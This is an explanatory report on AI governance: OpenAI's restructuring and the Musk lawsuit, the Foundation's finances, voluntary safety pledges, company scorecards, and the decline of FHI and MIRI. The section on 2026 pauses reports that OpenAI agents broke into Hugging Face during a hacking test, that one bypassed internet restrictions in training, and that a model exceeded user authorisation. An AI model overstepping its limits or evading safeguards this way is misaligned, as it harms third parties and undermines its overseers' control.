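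Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman gave up their seats and Altman accepted an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety, and stated that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

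Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but that right was of little use without a way to keep the company running afterwards. The directors had arranged neither alternative funding nor a successor the staff would accept. The episode doesn't prove that such a board must always lose, because these directors also refused to explain themselves to the people they needed to persuade. Employees chose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. A board that had shown senior staff its evidence first might have kept some of them, though it would still have had to compete with Microsoft's job offers and the share sale.

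### What the attorneys general required

In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, which would become debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary structure without profit caps. That December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit would own shares but give up control. Former employees, charities and Musk objected.

The objectors' allies included the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, who had more power than the old board. Both supervise charities and could have sued to stop a charity from giving up control for less than it was worth. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders.

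The new structure took effect in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object. The main conditions were:

- the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them;
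- on safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits;
- the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model;
- the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on its board;
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

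| | 2015–2019 | 2019–2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Non-profit | Non-profit controlling a capped-profit company | Foundation controlling a public benefit corporation |
| Investors' returns | None | Up to 100 times the investment for the earliest | No cap |
| Non-profit's financial claim | Everything | Whatever remained above the caps | 26% of the shares at first, and rights to more |
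| Control over the chief executive | Board could dismiss | Board could dismiss | Foundation chooses the directors who can dismiss |
| Outside supervision | Tax authorities and attorneys general | The same | The same, with written conditions |

These terms are stronger than any that a company ethics board obtained. Their weakness is that the Foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, so most of the people who could overrule the company's board were also members of it. Altman sits on both boards. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second.

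### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, first sued OpenAI in early 2024, withdrew the case and sued again in federal court that August. He failed to stop the conversion before trial (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. That left his claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them.

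The trust claim depended on whether Musk had given his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also questioned Brockman about writing in an early journal entry that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

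OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with "no strings attached", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts it, and that the company needed investors to compete with Google DeepMind. They said no agreement required it to remain a pure non-profit, and that Musk had never delivered the $1 billion he promised. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control himself and stopped donating when they refused. If Musk was willing to run a for-profit OpenAI in 2018, it is harder to believe that he objected to profit itself. But a charity's assets deserve protection whatever its donors' motives.

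Musk wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring reversed, and as much as $150 billion paid to charity. His expert witness had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. That is about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk gave, so the witness credited early donors with a great deal of value that later investors and staff paid for or produced.

The jury never ruled on the merits of Musk's claims. California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk sued in August 2024, so the first claim had to concern harm after August 2021 and the second harm after August 2022. He argued that the breach became complete, or at least apparent to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI replied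 that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, two years after his direct donations ended. Musk's account of the caps is also doubtful, because investors were still demanding their removal in late 2024, according to Mint's history.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

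The jury evidently thought Musk had known enough to sue years earlier. It did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise or broken it, so the verdict neither proves that the conversion was proper nor justifies assuming that Musk would have won on the merits. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive rather than technical, but that is true only of the jury's view of what Musk knew.

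Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A week later, his lawyers were preparing the appeal, and some of his antitrust claims might still go to a second phase, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026. The appeal will be difficult to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one but don't concern the non-profit's mission. One is a dispute with OpenAI over trade secrets, in which Musk's AI company has appealed. In the other, his companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to dominate the chatbot market, and that case goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

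### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to its latest tax filing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). These holdings make it one of the largest charities in the United States.

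The OpenAI Foundation's stake has probably fallen below 26%. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If investors spent all of it on new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have shrunk to 26% × (1 − 122/852), or about 22%. A smaller stake would not reduce the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares.

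The Foundation has given away very little of this wealth. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The rule does not apply to the Foundation because it has filed its taxes as a public charity. Much of its wealth is also in shares that it can't easily sell.

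Hardly any of the money OpenAI's non-profit gave in 2025 went to advanced AI risk. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 non-profits under a scheme for community organisations, which was nearly the whole total. In 2024 OpenAI's non-profit gave only $7.6 million, but that included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley.

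The Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. It promised at least $1 billion for the year, as part of an earlier $25 billion pledge with no deadline. By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Health research is a major focus. The Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers safer models, defences against biological threats and protections for young users, so its name doesn't show how much money will go towards preventing a loss of control over AI.

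The Foundation's large stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to hesitate before restraining the company. If stopping the release of a model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion in equity, more than it promised to give away in 2026. Directors who think of the mission mainly as charitable giving might conclude that a delay costs too much. The attorneys general ruled out considering shareholders' profits in safety decisions, but a director could still count the lost grants as harm to the mission.

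### Who stopped the models in 2026?

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in August and September 2026. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August Axios reported, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

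On 20 September another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

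The Safety and Security Committee has the power to order OpenAI to shelve a model, but OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed whether the committee ordered this decision, approved it or only heard about it. Nor does OpenAI seem to have disclosed the committee's role in the training pauses, which are further from its best-known power, the power over releases. A committee can influence managers without a formal order if they expect it to refuse permission. The committee's minutes, or a letter from it to the attorneys general, could show whether that happened.

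The pauses are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI would delay valuable products for safety reasons. They are weaker evidence of non-profit control, because an ordinary company might have done the same. A model that goes beyond its instructions is hard to sell and could expose its maker to lawsuits. Meta, which is not controlled by a non-profit, also delayed a model that year over safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive.

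### What the non-profit gave up and what it kept

People who think that control was lost point to the profit caps as well as to November 2023. The caps would have sent most of the proceeds to the non-profit if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful. For example, if investors and staff were entitled to the first $1 trillion of profits and the non-profit to the rest, a total payout of $5 trillion would give the non-profit $4 trillion under the caps, but $1.3 trillion with a 26% stake. A total payout of $1 trillion would give it nothing under the caps and $260 billion with the stake. On these invented numbers, the caps are better for the non-profit once payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

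The restructuring therefore gave the Foundation more if OpenAI became a very large company, and less if it transformed the economy, which was the possibility OpenAI's founders had in mind when they set it up. The real terms were more complicated. An uncapped company may also find it easier to raise the money it needs to succeed, but critics are right that the non-profit gave up something valuable.

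Some critics also object to a change in the mission statement. In its 2023 tax filing, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its filing for 2024 dropped "safely", as a scholar of non-profit accountability pointed out in Mint. The removal of that word is weak evidence on its own, because the 2016 mission did not contain it either. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more telling, because it had been there from the start and described the main difference between OpenAI and an ordinary company.

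The structure's defenders have a strong case on funding. All the donations OpenAI ever received would not pay for a single frontier model today, and the Foundation's assets are now worth more than a thousand times as much on paper. If OpenAI had remained a pure charity, it would probably have become a minor laboratory while Google and others built the technology. Whether that would have been worse for safety depends on how much OpenAI sped up the race.

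Their claim that the structure is also a lasting check depends mostly on the attorneys general. In 2023 the directors gave in to the staff and Microsoft within a week, but the two attorneys general later persuaded OpenAI to abandon a plan its investors wanted. They could do so only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. No comparable official could have stopped Google from ending its talks with DeepMind. But the attorneys general can act only on what they know, and they are elected politicians with many other duties and few AI experts.

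OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public will test the arrangement. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing. Altman has suggested a listing is unlikely before 2027. New shareholders would add to the pressure for profit, but a listing would also let more people enforce the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue a private public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose must together own at least 2% of it, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Once the company is listed, they would need only $2 million in shares.

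## Whether published principles and pledges change conduct

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because charities have legal duties. Almost nobody has a legal duty to follow the principles that researchers and companies published in the 2010s, and most of the companies' later safety pledges were also voluntary. Principles and pledges can still affect conduct if people find them persuasive, fear embarrassment, or write them into laws and contracts.

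### Voting at Asilomar

The best-known principles on advanced AI came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The organisers drafted the principles from earlier reports and surveyed attendees about them before the meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). At the meeting, small groups rewrote the draft, sometimes producing competing versions of one principle, and the organisers polled everybody on each version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

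The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles under "Longer-term issues." They include planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, putting strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A separate principle addresses racing between developers: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

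This was unusually direct language for 2017, and some who endorsed it were in a position to act on it. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others among the signatories, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI also signed.

But a 90% threshold favours statements that people with different views can interpret differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed that nobody should assume strong upper limits on what AI can do. He also told the organisers that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who later criticised Google's council, attended the conference and said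 the drafting was especially hard because the field had "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018, and a member of its lower house proposed another resolution supporting them in 2023. Records conflict on whether the second resolution was adopted. A bill-tracking site's copy of the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows it waiting in a committee, while AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* lists it as enacted in November 2024. Its adoption would make little practical difference, because a resolution of this kind expresses support and doesn't require anyone to do anything.

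### The engineers' version

When the IEEE, an engineers' association, began its ethics initiative in 2016, it set up a committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, led by people from MIRI and FLI. In early drafts of the IEEE's guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, the committee warned that it might be difficult to add safety to a very capable system after building it. The main edition, published in 2019, has no chapter on the subject. At about the same time, the European Commission's expert group cut back its passage on long-term risk.

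The IEEE went further than the Asilomar conference in making ethics something an auditor can check. In 2021 it published IEEE 7000, a standard procedure for finding and recording ethical concerns while designing a system. A customer can require a supplier to follow the standard and can ask for the records. However, the standard governs how engineers design a product, so a company could follow every step and still build a system it can't control.

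### What the guidelines had in common

By 2019, researchers had begun surveying the published guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016, and sorted their contents into 11 principles. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff chose 22 major guidelines that were recent, general and of more than national importance. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents from 37 countries, mostly drawn from two existing collections.

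| Study | Documents | Most common themes | Advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency (73 documents), fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) | No category of its own |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Privacy (82%), fairness (82%), accountability (77%) | Hagendorff complained that it got too little discussion |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | At least 17 recurring principles | Few documents dealt mainly with long-term problems |

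The guidelines agree more on which principles to list than on what those principles mean. In an example relayed by Corrêa and colleagues, a 2018 Chinese white paper accepts that AI may collect more information than people consented to give, whereas an Indian discussion paper calls for the public to understand enough to give proper consent. A tally of principles would count both as supporting privacy.

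The studies measure concern about advanced AI poorly. Jobin and colleagues put safety, security and every kind of harm under one principle, so their totals don't distinguish faulty medical software from a loss of human control. Their sample did include documents that discuss advanced AI, among them the Asilomar Principles, OpenAI's charter and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Corrêa's team created a category for documents mainly about problems such as superintelligence. Their mixed category was much larger, but a document could qualify for it by discussing unemployment or the environment, so its size doesn't show how many guidelines mention loss of control.

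### An experiment on software developers

Very few researchers have tested whether a code of ethics changes decisions about software. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

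Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting a colleague's mistake and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, participants could agree to write software that would cheat an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

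Knowing about the scandal seems to have mattered more. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would write the software. But the researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, so these students may already have been more interested in ethics.

This experiment can't show that AI principles do nothing, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The study was too small to detect modest effects. If the code had cut the share of professionals willing to cheat from 40% to 30%, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in five. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, not what they did. In six of the eight earlier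 experiments they list on codes of ethics in other fields, people with a code made fewer unethical choices.

### Ethics staff inside companies

Interviews can cover workplace pressures that the experiment left out, such as bosses, deadlines and bonuses. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Many said their work began only after bad publicity and that their employers didn't reward it.

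Sanna Ali and three colleagues reported something similar in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to put AI ethics into products. Their companies organised work around product launches, so an ethics review looked like a delay. Managers judged staff by numbers, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. These conditions made it personally risky for ethics staff to raise concerns.

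People who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated, and these interviewees worked mostly on harms from existing products. But their accounts help explain how a company can publish sincere principles and still ignore them. Tying a product manager's bonus to the launch date is enough to cause this, even if nobody rejects the principles.

### Can principles bind anyone?

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the problem went deeper than bad management. Many AI guidelines resemble the four principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), which have had real influence on doctors. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), he argued that they work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

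- doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a duty of care, whereas developers work for companies with other interests;
- medicine has a long history of working out what good conduct requires;
- it has tested ways of turning principles into decisions at the bedside;
- a doctor who breaks the rules can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise.

AI developers don't need a licence, so no professional body can revoke one. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes Hagendorff's related complaint that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

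Björn Lundgren, another philosopher, replied to critics who had gone further and called guidelines useless. *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023) argued that these critics had not proved their claim, and that guidelines can be worth having even though they don't settle every case or enforce themselves. The European guidelines support Lundgren, since most of their seven requirements became duties in the AI Act, but they also support Mittelstadt, because it took a law with fines to make anybody follow them. The two positions are compatible, since a voluntary text can give legislators something to copy even if it does very little in the meantime.

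### Grading the companies

Since about 2023, outsiders have been able to check more specific promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on their eight pledges to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the pledge to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a careful company might keep its security arrangements secret.

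The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights. FLI published the average grades and the evidence but kept each expert's grades confidential.

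| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
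| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may not be a neutral grader, because it also campaigns for AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for it in February 2026. FLI also chose the panel, which includes Stuart Russell, who once received one of its grants, and Sneha Revanur, who runs an advocacy group. Two of the 37 headings concern a company's dealings with FLI: whether it answered the questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A company may have good reasons to reject that statement and still take safety seriously.

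This bias probably affects some letter grades but not the broad picture. The statement is one of ten headings in one of six areas. If a reviewer weighted the headings equally and the areas equally, and gave a company an F instead of an A for refusing to endorse the statement, the company would lose 4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points. Without that loss, OpenAI would have had a C+ and Anthropic a B-. A difference of 0.07 points wouldn't have closed the gap between either of them and xAI.

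A more serious limitation is that the graders rely mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify the companies' claims or always tell poor transparency from poor practice. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, partly because of a more detailed safety framework. Legal deadlines are at least as likely as the desire for a better grade to have prompted that change, since several companies expanded their frameworks as deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

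### When a pledge becomes expensive

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons influenced at least one business decision. Google made the promise in its 2018 principles, after the staff protest over Project Maven. That October, it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required, so the principles may have cost it less than the contract's full value. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar Principles, announced the new version with a colleague, and they cited global competition over AI.

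Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy made a more demanding pledge, to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company added tighter security and new protections against questions about making weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for them.

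Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company instead offered to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping alone.

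Kaplan's argument has some merit. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, customers and researchers would move to companies that it considers less careful. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to. Anthropic also removed the promise before it had to pause, so it lost the chance to find out whether any competitor would have followed.

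OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Hassabis said he would support a pause. But they all wanted the other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. If four companies will each pause only after seeing the other three do so, none of them will pause, even if all four would prefer to, unless somebody else sets the date and checks that they comply.

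Anthropic kept a different commitment even though it lost a contract as a result. It refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But a company can't easily enforce limits on uses that it never sees. When journalists later asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that a person had made the final decision, so the use did not violate the company's limits.

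### Did the signatories avoid cutting corners?

Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all signed the Asilomar principle on racing, and each helped lead a major AI company afterwards. Their companies' conduct is a fair test of whether the principle influenced the people who signed it.

Some of the cooperation they called for has happened. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones.

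The record on corner-cutting is worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce publicly that it was relaxing the requirements. Even so, lowering standards because a competitor has done so is almost exactly what the people at Asilomar feared.

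In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter calling on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. In 2026, FLI found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure connecting safety test results to release decisions.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 could count as evidence that principles change conduct, since the company lost time while competitors kept working. But the pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI was thinking of the Asilomar principles.

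The principle is too vague for anyone to judge clearly whether companies have followed it. It refers to "safety standards" without specifying which ones, and hardly any existed for advanced AI in 2017. If a company tests a model for one week when its staff wanted six, outsiders can call that cutting a corner only if somebody has established how long the tests should take. It is also hard to know whether companies would have behaved worse without the principle, because senior people at most of the leading Western laboratories signed it, which leaves few comparable companies without a signatory.

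## What insiders and outside researchers say went wrong

Several people who ran these institutions have written frankly about their failures, and outside researchers have offered their own explanations. None of them is neutral, since former staff may want to defend years of work, funders have grants to justify, and critics often compete with the institutions for attention and money. Their accounts are most believable when they go against the writer's own interests, or when people on opposite sides describe an event the same way.

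### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, and Open Philanthropy had recently given it what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. In 2020 the faculty, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. FHI never spent a large part of the donation, and it could rarely replace researchers who left. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

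Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's staff invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is more than 15 hours of work.

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, gives more of the faculty's side, though its publisher takes money from Open Philanthropy. The university told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the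 university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, so even the criticism of FHI comes mostly from its former staff.

The FHI insiders' admissions are persuasive because they could easily have blamed the faculty for everything. Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford, and struggled to replace its informal structure as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but had set FHI back by about a year.

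The Global Priorities Institute, a similar body in the same faculty, lasted longer than FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests an institute could work within the faculty's rules, but perhaps only by becoming more conventional than FHI wanted to be. FHI cared little for credentials or prestigious journals, and Sandberg thinks this independence helped it find important subjects before they became fashionable.

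In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile P. Torres, was about to publish an email Bostrom had written in 1996, so he published it himself with an apology. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and that August told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later denied that the email had anything to do with the closure. The email can't explain the hiring freeze, which began about two years before Bostrom published it. But the suspension removed FHI's director for months when the institute was already in danger, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with his staff.

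The dispute also did harm outside Oxford. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The money would have paid for outside software engineers, which made it too difficult for the university to accept, so the project never expanded.

### MIRI gives up on its main research

MIRI's leaders have been harder on their own work than most of their critics have. In 2017 they began looking for a way to build AI whose reasoning people could follow, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small corrections. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried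 it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI kept most of this research private, fearing that its results might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. That fear is reasonable if the research works, but other researchers can learn very little from a failure they can't study. The work was also expensive for a small field. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, more than two-thirds of the roughly $6.4 million it had received.

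After three years of looking for a better plan, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a separate strategy document, MIRI (2024) said it now aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

MIRI's leaders gave two main reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and in a poll in late 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. Officials and the public had also been more sympathetic than MIRI's leaders expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the most-visited page on the magazine's website for a week. But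 MIRI thought its new strategy, policy work, was very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan was even less likely to.

Some people at MIRI disagreed. One of them, Lisa Thiergart, wrote in a footnote to the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater strength. She thought technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A reader replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their failure doesn't show that the problem is too hard for people to solve. Another reader, commenting on a copy of the announcement, predicted that MIRI would fail in politics and only discourage technical researchers.

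MIRI's verdict on its own project deserves more weight than its verdict on the whole field. Soares had nothing to gain by calling his own work a failure. But he and his colleagues were judging rivals when they dismissed most of the work at other groups, and they had been pessimistic about those approaches for years.

### What funders found when they looked back

Funders publish far more about the grants they make than about how those grants turned out. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of FLI's first grant round is one of the exceptions. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people who worked on long-term risks, or were thinking of doing so, about what had influenced them. The survey can show which institutions recruited people, but not which ones put people off, because those people were not in the sample. In a review of its work in 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had been too slow to spend money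 on technical AI safety.

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere looked up the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. The fund makes relatively small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety, and it had supported the organisation Sempere worked for. About half of the grants had gone at least as well as expected, about a quarter had gone worse, and he found too little information to judge the rest. Excluding those would raise the success rate to about two-thirds, but the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since people whose projects fail have less reason to write about them.

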